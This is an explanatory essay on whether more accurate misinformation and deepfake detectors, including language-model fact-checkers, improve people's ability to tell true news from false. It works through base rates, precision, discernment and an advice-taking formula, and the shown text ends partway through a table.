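# Do more accurate misinformation detectors help people judge better?

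## What detectors do, and how help to people is measured

A misinformation detector is an automated system that judges whether a claim, article, image or post is false. Its output on one item, such as true, false or unsure, is its verdict. Developers usually compare detectors by how often their verdicts are right. Tafur and Sarkar (2023) point out in *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* that these comparisons usually run on a fixed set of test items, with no reader involved. A platform that displays verdicts also wants them to help people judge the news better. Accurate verdicts don't always have this effect. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines, yet readers who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones.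 How much does improving a detector improve its readers' judgment, and what limits the effect?

### Kinds of detector

Developers train text classifiers on articles or statements that someone has already marked true or false, until the classifiers can reproduce those labels. Some classifiers use wording and style, some compare the text with a store of known facts, and others use the source or how the story spreads between accounts. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) reviewed 248 papers on text-based detection and found systems that classify single claims, articles, user accounts, networks of accounts and entire websites. Many of these systems rely on proxies for falsehood, such as emotional tone, without checking any facts, so an author who knows the proxy can avoid it.

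Image and video detectors instead judge whether a camera or a generative model produced the pictures. They therefore pass real footage with a false caption and flag a generated illustration of a true story. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 video detectors. These look for faint frequency patterns that generators leave in the pixels, inconsistent motion from frame to frame, or oddities in the scene that a model trained on both images and language can describe. Social media platforms compress videos at every repost, which removes much of the pixel evidence.

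A language model with web search reads the claim, sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and writes a verdict with reasons. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built one such chatbot for their experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and received up to 25 search results per query. They instructed it to open with True, False or Unverifiable, stay under 300 words, cite at least three sources and end with a follow-up question.

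People mainly see verdicts as warning labels, credibility scores or chatbot replies. A warning label is a short line attached to an item; Tafur and Sarkar used one on true articles as well as false ones. A credibility score is a number, such as the well-known 0 to 100 ratings published by the company NewsGuard. Journalists give those ratings to whole news sites, whereas a detector can attach a probability to a single story. Chatbot replies have grown fast on the social network X, where a user can write "@grok is this true?" under a post and the platform's AI assistant, Grok, answers in public within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

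### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector checks 100 posts, of which 20 are false, with these results:

| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True posts | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 items, 20 of them false, and flags 15 of the false items and 10 of the true ones. Its accuracy is the share of all items it classifies correctly, which is 15 false items plus 70 true ones out of 100, or 85%. Its recall is the share of false items it flags, which is 15 of 20, or 75%. The 10 true items it flags are false alarms. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are false, which is 15 of 25, or 60%. Four in ten of its warnings are therefore on true items, despite its 85% accuracy.

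Accuracy can also flatter a detector that does nothing. A program that passed every post in the table would score 80% and catch no falsehood at all. Liu and colleagues met the mirror image of this problem. About 70% of the 10,000 videos in their test collection are AI-manipulated, so calling every video fake yields about 70% accuracy, and none of the 18 detectors did better. They therefore also set each detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms on only 1% of real videos. Under that condition no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. (Precision, too, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items in a collection that are false.)

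Published scores need similar care. Among the papers in Xiao and Mayer's review that report performance, about 70% give an accuracy above 80% on at least one task, but the methods do poorly on content unlike their training data. *Yesterday's News* (2024) reports the same weakness for articles from publishers that were not in a classifier's training data. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video detectors on clips, made with recent video generators, of people speaking to an audience, an interviewer or a camera. It measured how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, where 50% is no better than guessing. One detector fell from 94% on an older collection to 50% on the new one.

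How well language models check claims depends on what they can read. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, averaged over the six grades. Standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Built-in reasoning added little and web search added a moderate amount, while summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best model's score to 0.90. But those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the high score mostly reflects finding the right fact-check and repeating it, and is weaker evidence of how well models would judge claims that no one has checked yet. The models also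 date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026.

### Measuring the help to people

Experimenters test whether a detector's verdicts help by showing people a mix of true and false items, with and without the verdicts. Unaided accuracy is the share of items a person judges correctly without the verdicts, and assisted accuracy is the share with them. Some studies ask whether people believe an item, and others ask whether they would share it. DeVerna and colleagues asked separate groups the two questions in their 2024 experiment, because judging accuracy first may change people's answers about sharing.

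The obvious measure of success would be a fall in belief in false news. It fails, because a person who doubts everything scores perfectly on it. Such a reader believes 0% of false headlines, and also 0% of true ones, and so has learned nothing about which is which. Researchers therefore use discernment, which is how much more often a person believes (or would share) true items than false ones:

discernment = share of true items believed − share of false items believed

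For the reader who doubts everything this gives zero, as it does for a reader who believes everything.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, give an example that can be read as a before and after. Suppose a group believes 80% of true news and 50% of false news before an intervention, and 50% of true news and 20% of false news after it. Belief in both has fallen by 30 percentage points, so discernment, the difference between them, is still 30 points. The group has become more skeptical but no better at telling true news from false. When half of the items are true, accuracy equals 50% plus half of discernment, so the group judges 65% of items correctly both before and after. Pfänder and Altay track the shift with a second measure, skepticism bias, which is the error on true news minus the error on false news. It goes from −30 points (20 − 50) to +30 points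 (50 − 20).

Even discernment can mislead. If people believe nearly everything, a general shift towards doubt can lower their belief in false items more than in true ones. For example, a group that believes about 95% of true items and 80% of false items has a discernment of 15 points. If everyone became more suspicious to the same degree, those figures might fall to 80% and 50%. Discernment would double to 30 points, even though no one had become better at telling true items from false ones.

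Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first developed for tasks such as reading radar screens, deals with this by assuming that each item leaves a person with some impression of truthfulness, and that the person believes every item whose impression lies above a personal cut-off. From the two shares one can then calculate two quantities, which Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, write as

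d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(T) + z(F)]

Here T is the share of true items believed, F is the share of false items believed, and z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell) curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart true and false items seem to the person. Response bias, c, measures the person's cut-off for believing an item, and a higher value means more doubt. In the group whose belief fell from 95% to 80% for true items and from 80% to 50% for false ones, d′ barely changes (0.80 to 0.84) while c rises from −1.24 to −0.42. Most experiments in this field report plain discernment, which is easier to read. It is a fair guide if the report also gives belief in true and false items separately, so that readers can see whether both fell.

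People often doubt true things outside the laboratory as well. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected requests in which users of X asked Grok to check a post. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system, given a sample of the same posts, agreed with about four in five of Grok's true verdicts and about four in five of its false ones. People who ask for a check seem to doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Correction systems mostly address the inaccurate posts. For example, Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, cannot display a note confirming that a post is accurate.

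### How well people do unaided

The best evidence on news comes from Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, which pools 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, and the average gap was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), the simple averages were 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. In the studies with data on individuals, 80% of participants rated true news above false news, so the result doesn't come from a small group of experts.

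People also err slightly more often by doubting true news than by believing false news, with a skepticism bias of 0.32 standard deviations. Participants were more skeptical of stories that did not suit their political side, whether true or false, but they told true from false about equally well either way. If people generally doubt true news more often than they believe false news, a detector that only flags falsehoods addresses the less common error.

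This finding may not hold generally. Nearly all of these studies took their false stories from fact-checking sites, which pick claims that someone has already thought worth refuting and managed to refute. In the three papers that used new headlines from news outlets, participants were worse at telling true stories from false ones and leaned towards believing too much. Readers would most need a detector for new stories, because human fact-checkers have not reached them yet. Asking participants whether a story is accurate may also make them more careful than they are when scrolling.

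Generated pictures are harder for people to judge than news headlines, though the size of the gap varies. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), participants told real photographs from deliberately difficult generated ones with 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) found that 87 people judged videos with 60% accuracy. The table puts the studies that report both kinds of error on one scale. For video, "believed" means "judged real".

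| Study | Material | True or real items believed | False or generated items believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfänder and Altay | News, 67 articles | 60* | 36* | 24 points |
| Tafur and Sarkar | 40 short news articles | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 36 videos | 64% | 43% | 21 points |
| Shykula and colleagues | Videos of people speaking | 76% | 47% | 29 points |
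| Liu and colleagues | 22 compressed videos | 67% | 56% | 11 points |

*Average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, not shares of items.

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each team chose its own items, and Liu and colleagues deliberately removed cues that viewers could have used. Still, most of the values lie between 20 and 30 points, which on a balanced set means an unaided accuracy of 60 to 65%. That leaves a lot of room for a good detector to help. AI specialists did no better than undergraduates in the only study that compared them, by Liu and colleagues.

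There are three views on why a detector that is more accurate than its readers does not simply raise them to its own level. One is that detectors need to be better, since people can learn little from verdicts that fail on new material or raise too many false alarms. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond AI advice* that the problem is how people use the verdicts, because they cannot tell well enough when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The third view is that readers are the wrong users, and that detectors would do more good if platforms and professional fact-checkers used them. Developers have seldom taken a position on this. For *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) reviewed 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and found that few discuss thoroughly who should use the tool and how.

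## From a detector's score to a warning people can use

Most detectors don't produce a verdict directly. They give each item a number, and whoever runs the detector decides how high the number must be before readers see a warning. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, show how to get such a number from a language model. They gave a model a social media post, asked whether its claim was true or false, and read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "True" and "False" as its next word. The score is

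score = P(False) / [P(True) + P(False)]

If "False" has a probability of 0.6 and "True" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. AlDahoul and Zaki counted any score above 0.5 as a verdict of false. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so they asked those models for a rating from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false). Trained classifiers for text, images and video also output a score, and someone must choose a threshold to turn it into a verdict.

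The cut-off score for a warning is called the threshold, and 0.5 is only a convention. Lowering the threshold catches more false items but also puts warnings on more true ones, while raising it does the reverse. A platform can also set two thresholds and show "unsure" for scores between them.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of false items and flags 10% of true ones, and its scores for true items and for false items each follow a bell curve of the same width. To catch 99% of false items, its operator would have to lower the threshold until the detector flagged about 41% of true items. If the operator instead raised the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of true items, the detector would catch about 59% of false ones. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many true and false items the detector will process.

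### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose the detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 posts, half of them false. It flags 4,500 false posts and 500 true ones, so its precision is 90%. In a feed where only 200 of 10,000 posts are false, the same detector flags 180 false posts and 980 true ones. Its precision is then about 16%, so roughly five in six warnings are on true posts.

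The relation is easiest to see as a ratio:

flagged false posts / flagged true posts = (false posts / true posts) × (recall / false-alarm rate)

The feed has 49 true posts for every false one. The detector flags 90% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones, so it gives 9 correct warnings for every 49 incorrect ones. Raising recall to 100% would increase that ratio by only a ninth. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would increase it tenfold, and larger cuts are possible. The table shows what several changes would do in the same feed.

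| Detector | False posts flagged (of 200) | True posts flagged (of 9,800) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 10% false alarms | 180 | 980 | 16% | 90.0% |
| Better at catching falsehoods: 99% recall, 10% false alarms | 198 | 980 | 17% | 90.2% |
| Better at sparing true posts: 90% recall, 1% false alarms | 180 | 98 | 65% | 98.8% |
| Original detector, higher threshold: 59% recall, 1% false alarms | 119 | 98 | 55% | 98.2% |
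| Original detector, lower threshold: 99% recall, 41% false alarms | 198 | 3,982 | 5% | 60.2% |
| Calls everything true | 0 | 0 | none | 98.0% |

A program that calls every post true would be 98% accurate here, eight points more than the original detector. Accuracy also doesn't show most of the gain from the better detectors. The one that flags 90% of false posts and only 1% of true ones is less than a point more accurate than this useless program.

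When fakes are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be wrong. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images were synthetic, the single detector would have a precision (the share of flagged items that are fake) of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble flagged real images about nine times as often. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a system that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of ordinary interactions. When attacks fall from 1% of interactions to 0.1%, its precision drops from 48% to 8%. A common measure of detectors, the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item, wouldn't change. Before a platform shows warnings, it needs to know how many of them would be correct, and developers who report only that measure leave this out.

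### How common false content is

Estimates of the base rate vary widely depending on what researchers count. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain examined a sample of posts from October 2025 that favored widely viewed posts. They judged about 25% of posts on TikTok to be false or misleading, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

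These shares would probably be much lower for a whole feed. On most platforms, the team found posts by searching for keywords on five subjects prone to misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine, and half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misleading claims. The team also left out entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts when calculating the shares.

Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested how uncertain such figures are in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, using the project's earlier data from spring 2025. Sampling error alone gave a range of 18 to 23% for TikTok. Once they allowed for the choice of keywords, the range widened to 13 to 26%. Disagreement between fact-checkers had less effect. The estimates also differed by language, from 5% for Spanish posts to 17.5% for French ones, so warnings based on a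 single threshold would be much more reliable in some languages than in others.

Studies of news consumption give lower figures. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, put misinformation at about 5% or less of the online news that people in the United States and Europe consume. Most of the studies behind that figure counted everything from an unreliable website as misinformation and left out personal posts, group chats and memes. The definition used can affect the figure more than the platform studied. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study, includes in its table of earlier measurements one that covered vaccine links on Facebook in the United States in early 2021. Links flagged by fact-checkers drew 0.3% of 2.7 billion views, while links from sites judged unreliable drew 5.1%.

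Applied to these base rates, a detector with 90% recall would have the following precision.

| Setting | Base rate | Precision with 10% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine links on Facebook, flagged by fact-checkers | 0.3% | 3% | 21% |
| LinkedIn, high-risk subjects | 1% | 8% | 48% |
| Online news, United States and Europe | 5% | 32% | 83% |
| X, high-risk subjects | 11% | 52% | 91% |
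| TikTok, high-risk subjects | 25% | 75% | 97% |
| Typical experiment | 50% | 90% | 99% |

A platform can therefore raise precision without improving the detector, by running it only where false items are common. If a detector checks only health videos on TikTok, a much larger share of its warnings will be correct than if it checks every post. Checking the posts that readers ask about has a similar effect. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok judged nearly half of the posts false, which is far above any of the measured base rates for feeds.

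### When belief in true news matters more

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier draw a broader conclusion from the low base rate. They simulated 1,000 people reading news of which 5% was misinformation. Following typical experimental results, their simulated readers accepted 60% of reliable items and 30% of misinformation. The score for the whole population was the share of all news that was reliable and accepted, minus the share that was misinformation and accepted:

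0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.555

With Acerbi and colleagues' starting values, the score would rise by 0.015 if nobody accepted any misinformation, and by 0.0095 for each extra percentage point of belief in reliable news. They report that one extra point was enough to match the effect of eliminating false beliefs. Their starting values give about 1.6 points, which is still very little. They conclude that more effort should go into helping people accept reliable news.

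Critics can object that some falsehoods do far more damage than an average true story does good, for example by persuading a patient to refuse treatment. Acerbi and colleagues reply that reliable information could counter each damaging falsehood, and that accepting that information would do as much good as the falsehood would do harm. This holds only if the information reaches the same person in time. They also acknowledge that misinformation may be rare partly because of existing efforts against it, so they are arguing about where to put additional effort, not for stopping current work.

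The argument also weakens as the base rate rises. If the base rate were the 25% that Science Feedback measured on TikTok, and people still accepted 60% of true posts and 30% of false ones, belief in true posts would have to rise by 10 percentage points to match the effect of eliminating belief in false ones. The argument is strong for ordinary news in Europe and the United States but much weaker for health videos on TikTok.

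The simulation implies that a detector's false alarms do a lot of harm. Suppose a warning lowers belief by 20 percentage points whether it is right or wrong. In the feed of 10,000 posts, with one reader per post, the original detector's 180 correct warnings would keep 36 readers from believing a false post, but its 980 false alarms would keep 196 from believing a true one. Readers would make 160 fewer correct judgments than with no detector.

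### What experiments with half false items leave out

The same detector would look like a success in the usual experiment, where half the posts are false. With 10,000 posts, its warnings would prevent 900 false beliefs and 100 true ones, a net gain of 800 correct judgments. Discernment would rise by 16 points in both settings because it doesn't depend on the proportion of true and false posts.

Participants in such experiments also see warnings that are mostly right. Berger and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 54 videos, half of them deepfakes, in which participants saw the predictions of a detector with 78% accuracy. If the detector was equally accurate on real and fake videos, 78% of its warnings in the experiment would be right, compared with about 7% in a feed where 2% of videos were fake. People who saw that many mistaken warnings might learn to ignore them, including the correct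 ones, or might come to distrust real videos, but an experiment in which half the items are false can't show which would happen.

Such experiments can still measure how a person reacts to a single verdict. Researchers can report separately how belief changes after a correct warning, a false alarm, a missed falsehood and a true item that the detector doesn't flag. Anyone can then weight the four effects by the base rate of a particular feed, as in the calculation above. The results also apply more directly to chatbots that answer readers' questions, where the mix of true and false posts is closer to even.

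### Scores on unfamiliar material

These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same outside the test, but they often get worse. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 95 detectors with 200 people on a standard collection of videos and on new phone videos of everyday activities. On the phone videos, the detectors' accuracy was 0.537, close to guessing, while people reached 0.784. The detectors tended to flag authentic videos as fake, while people tended to miss high-quality fakes. People who relied on warnings from these detectors would often have judged the phone videos less accurately than they did alone.

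People have no lasting advantage, though, because they also get worse at spotting fakes as generators improve. Shykula and colleagues showed participants short silent clips from three collections. Participants recognised 70 to 75% of the fakes in the two older collections but only 53% in the newest, while their accuracy on real clips hardly differed.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on generated videos of crisis events from nine sources. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and source, the detector rated real videos as more suspicious than fakes more often than the reverse. With thresholds set to flag 5% of real videos, the detectors caught on average between 3% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of videos at random would have caught about 5% of the fakes.

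One cause of the drop, which Liu and colleagues note, is that real and generated videos in older collections often differ in frame rate or file encoding, so a detector can score well by learning those differences. Another is that each generator leaves its own traces. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) reports that its detector still classified more than 92% of real videos correctly on new collections, with one exception, but its ability to catch fakes did not carry over. Detectors made the opposite error on phone videos, flagging too many as fake. An operator therefore can't know in advance whether to raise or lower the threshold for new material.

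Some detectors lose less accuracy on unfamiliar videos. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) tested a detector on two unfamiliar collections without retraining it. On the easier one, it wrongly flagged 65 of 1,000 real videos and caught 941 of 1,000 fakes. On videos gathered from the internet, it wrongly flagged 113 and caught 902. Accuracy fell only from about 94% to 89%, but in a feed with 2% fakes, the share of flagged videos that are fake would fall from 23% to 14%, because the false-alarm rate nearly doubled.

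Operators can check for this drop on their own platform by fact-checking a few hundred of the posts that the detector has flagged. This gives a direct estimate of the detector's precision, which readers can use to judge how far to trust a warning. Recall is harder to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 posts from a feed with 2% false posts contains only about 20 false ones.

### Language models as fact-checkers

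Current language models range from excellent to poor at this task, depending mostly on the claims and the evidence they receive. *SciTrue* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims against supplied evidence, is near the top. A version that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.2 out of 100 on a development set of paired claims. *SciTrue* also found that the order of the released items gave away the answers, and corrected for it. Without that correction, the score would have been a weaker measure of the system's ability to check claims.

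Scores are lower for political claims when the models are given no evidence. In October 2026 AlDahoul and Zaki asked seven commercial models for one-word verdicts on 800 claims that PolitiFact had rated clearly true or clearly false. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims called true and the share of false claims called false. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.79. The two weakest, GPT-5.4 mini (0.62) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.63), called 68 to 70% of true claims false. Their scores imply that they also caught more than 90% of the false claims, so a developer who measured only that share, known as recall, would have thought them very good.

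Those results probably understate what the models can do, because AlDahoul and Zaki switched extended reasoning off or kept it low. But more computation doesn't always help. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open models 300 real claims, along with evidence that fact-checkers had collected, mixed with irrelevant passages. The models could label each claim supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence or impossible to decide. A 9-billion-parameter model got 186 right, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Asking the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196. A model's score can therefore depend more on how readily it declines to decide than on its size.

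### Detectors that agree overall and flag different posts

Two models with nearly identical scores can still put warnings on different posts. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on Reddit posts about cancer that experts had labelled. About 40% of the test posts contained misinformation. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash each caught 98% of the misinformation and correctly left about 83% of the other posts unflagged. The researchers picked these two models and ran them on 133,813 further posts.

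GPT-4o flagged 2.2% of these posts and Gemini 2.8%. The two gave the same verdict on 97.6% of all posts, but most of those were posts that neither model flagged. Two detectors that flagged posts at random at these rates would agree about 95% of the time. Of the 4,883 posts that at least one model flagged, both flagged only 1,730, or 35%. Another 1,203 would carry a warning only if the platform used GPT-4o, and 1,950 only if it used Gemini.

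Warning about a post only when both models flagged it, instead of when either did, would cut the number of warnings on the full collection by almost two thirds. On the labelled test, the same change lowered recall only from 98.7% to 97.4%. Pessianzadeh and colleagues had chosen test posts on which several other models agreed, so the test contained few borderline cases.

Several models can agree that a post is misinformation and still be wrong. The team drew 200 of its 400 test posts from those that several models had jointly marked as misinformation, but the experts found misinformation in only 161 of the 400. By the experts' standard, the models were therefore wrong on at least 39 of the 200, or about one in five.

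The test also made the models look worse than they would on ordinary posts, because many of its harmless posts were ones that other models had already mistaken for misinformation. Both models wrongly flagged about 17% of the test's harmless posts. At that rate, each would have flagged more than 20,000 posts in the full collection, but neither flagged more than 3,700. The base-rate calculation therefore needs a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary posts from the platform.

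Two models can label the same claim false but give different reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared the fallacies that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 found in scientific claims. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.43 to 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Readers who ask different chatbots about the same false claim may therefore get different explanations of why it is false.

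## How much of an accuracy gain reaches the reader's judgement

A platform that knows how accurate its detector is on its own posts still can't tell from that alone how much a better one would help. The benefit depends on what readers do when a verdict contradicts them, because a verdict they already agree with changes nothing. Berger and colleagues describe this with a short formula, which they use to compare advice with having a second person settle disagreements between a person and an AI.

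### The advice-taking formula

The formula needs four numbers. Two of them are the person's unaided accuracy, h, and the AI's accuracy on the same items, a. Uptake of correct advice, R, is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's verdict when it is right. Uptake of wrong advice, W, is how often people who were right switch to the AI's verdict when it is wrong. Then

assisted accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a)(1 − W) + (1 − h)·a·R

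The first term covers the items that both the person and the AI get right. Berger and colleagues assume that nobody changes their mind when the AI agrees with them, so these all stay correct. The second term covers the items that only the person gets right, where the person keeps the correct answer with probability 1 − W. The third covers the items that only the AI gets right, where the person switches to the correct answer with probability R. Items that both get wrong stay wrong and add nothing.

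Collecting the terms that contain a gives

assisted accuracy = h(1 − W) + a[hW + (1 − h)R]

Each extra point of AI accuracy therefore adds hW + (1 − h)R points to assisted accuracy. A high uptake of wrong advice increases this gain, because people who follow the AI when it is wrong benefit most when it makes fewer mistakes.

Berger and colleagues estimated R and W from ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI was right and people disagreed with it, they adopted its verdict 34% of the time. When it was wrong and they disagreed, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so W is 20%. For a reader with an unaided accuracy of 65%, near the top of the usual range for news and videos, the slope is

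0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.34 = 0.249

When the AI's accuracy rises, this reader's accuracy rises by about a quarter as much. Berger and colleagues don't report this ratio. It and the example below are calculated here from their formula and rates. The example uses 10,000 items and an increase in the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85%.

| Reader alone | AI | Items, AI at 75% | Judged correctly in the end | Items, AI at 85% | Judged correctly in the end |
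|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,875 | 4,875 | 5,525 | 5,525 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,625 | 1,300 | 975 | 780 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,625 | 893 | 2,975 | 1,012 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 875 | 0 | 525 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 7,068 | 10,000 | 7,317 |

When the AI gets 1,000 more items right, the reader gets 249 more right, which raises assisted accuracy from 70.7% to 73.2%. Even a perfect AI would lift this reader only to 76.9%, because the reader would still reject two thirds of its corrections. A detector with 75% accuracy would also lift readers to 76.9% if they took its correct advice 58% of the time instead of 34% and followed its wrong advice no more often than they do now.

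Advice can also make readers less accurate. They break even when it corrects as many errors as it introduces, which is when (1 − h)·a·R = h(1 − a)W. With these rates, that happens at an AI accuracy of about 52%. The detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested on phone videos were only slightly more accurate, at 53.7%. People judging those videos without AI were right far more than 65% of the time, which raises the break-even point.

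The slope hardly depends on how good the reader is. It averages W and R, weighted by how often the reader is right and wrong, so with these rates it always lies between 0.20 and 0.34.

### How solid the two rates are

Only two of the ten datasets concern misinformation, one with deepfake videos and one with headlines. Several of the others involve doctors, who may treat advice differently from people scrolling through a feed. In the headline data, Berger and colleagues counted every "unsure" from ChatGPT as wrong, which put its accuracy at 52%.

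The rates may also be too high. In five datasets the same people answered before and after seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues could count who switched. In the others, different people answered with and without advice, and the team inferred switching from the difference between the groups. Where the advised group had moved away from the AI's verdict, the team recorded an uptake of zero instead of a negative number. Random differences between groups can then push the average up. (The same rule sets implausibly large shifts to zero, which works in the other direction.)

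The uptake rates can be checked against the paper's other estimates. Across the ten datasets, advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points on items the AI got right and lowered it by about 5.3 points on items it got wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the net gain was about 3 points. People were wrong and the AI right on 21% of items, and people were right and the AI wrong on 13%, so the uptake rates of 34% and 20% imply a larger gain of about 4.5 points (0.21 × 34 − 0.13 × 20).

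The smaller figures also imply a flatter slope. Advice lowers people's accuracy by 5.3 points on items the AI gets wrong and raises it by 5.5 points on items the AI gets right. If the AI went from wrong to right on an item, people's accuracy on it would rise by 10.8 points, which makes the slope about 0.11. This estimate is rough because the items an AI gets wrong differ from those it gets right. These data suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of an improvement in the AI's accuracy reaches the people it advises.

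### Which items the AI gets better at

The formula applies the AI's improvement equally to easy and hard items, but a real improvement may fall mostly on one kind. When the AI stops misjudging an item that the reader would judge correctly alone, the reader's chance of a correct final judgement rises from 80% to 100%. For an item the reader would get wrong alone, the chance rises from 0% to 34%. A 10-point gain in AI accuracy therefore raises readers' accuracy by 2.0 points if it falls entirely on items they would get right alone, and by 3.4 points if it falls entirely on items they would get wrong. Developers who want to help readers should therefore test detectors separately on the stories that most people misjudge.

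A related difficulty arises when the AI and the reader rely on the same clues. Imagine a reader who doubts a headline because of its sensational wording, and a classifier trained on style that flags it for the same wording. The warning feels like confirmation, although it adds no evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who adds up the evidence from both sources and may count the shared part twice. Let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and β the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy when

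λ > 1 − β/2

A person who gives the AI's evidence full weight risks losing accuracy if they already have more than half of its clues. The loss is usually small. By Kong and colleagues' formula, a person who is 65% accurate unaided would fall to about 64% at worst if they gave full weight to an AI with no clues of its own.

Distrusting the AI partly protects people from this double counting. Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a much weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI's evidence about 28.5% of the weight it deserved. At that weight, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before a better AI could do harm.

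People in ChatBench still gained 21 points of accuracy from the AI, far more than Berger and colleagues found. Strong evidence can outweigh a weak first impression even when people heavily discount it, so low trust doesn't always mean a small benefit. Kong and colleagues estimate that the right level of trust would have added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

R and W may also change as the AI improves. Suppose readers notice that the detector's accuracy has risen from 75% to 85% and follow it more often, raising R from 34% to 44% and W from 20% to 30%. Assisted accuracy then reaches 75.2% instead of 73.2%, and readers gain nearly half as much accuracy as the detector did. But a better detector's remaining mistakes may also be more convincing. If R stayed at 34% and W doubled to 40%, assisted accuracy would be 71.2%, only half a point higher than with the 75% detector.

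### Telling good advice from bad

R and W both depend on how well people can tell correct advice from wrong advice and on how willing they are to follow advice at all. Berger and colleagues separate these two factors with d′ and c, the signal detection measures that Pfänder and Altay apply to belief in news. Berger and colleagues use R in place of the share of true items believed and W in place of the share of false items believed. d′ then measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong, and a positive c means a general tendency to reject advice. The pooled rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people were poor judges of the advice and reluctant to take it.

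The two shortcomings affect the benefit of a better detector differently. The table shows the formula's results for readers who are 65% accurate without advice but differ in how they treat it.

| Reader | R | W | AI at 50% | AI at 75% | AI at 85% |
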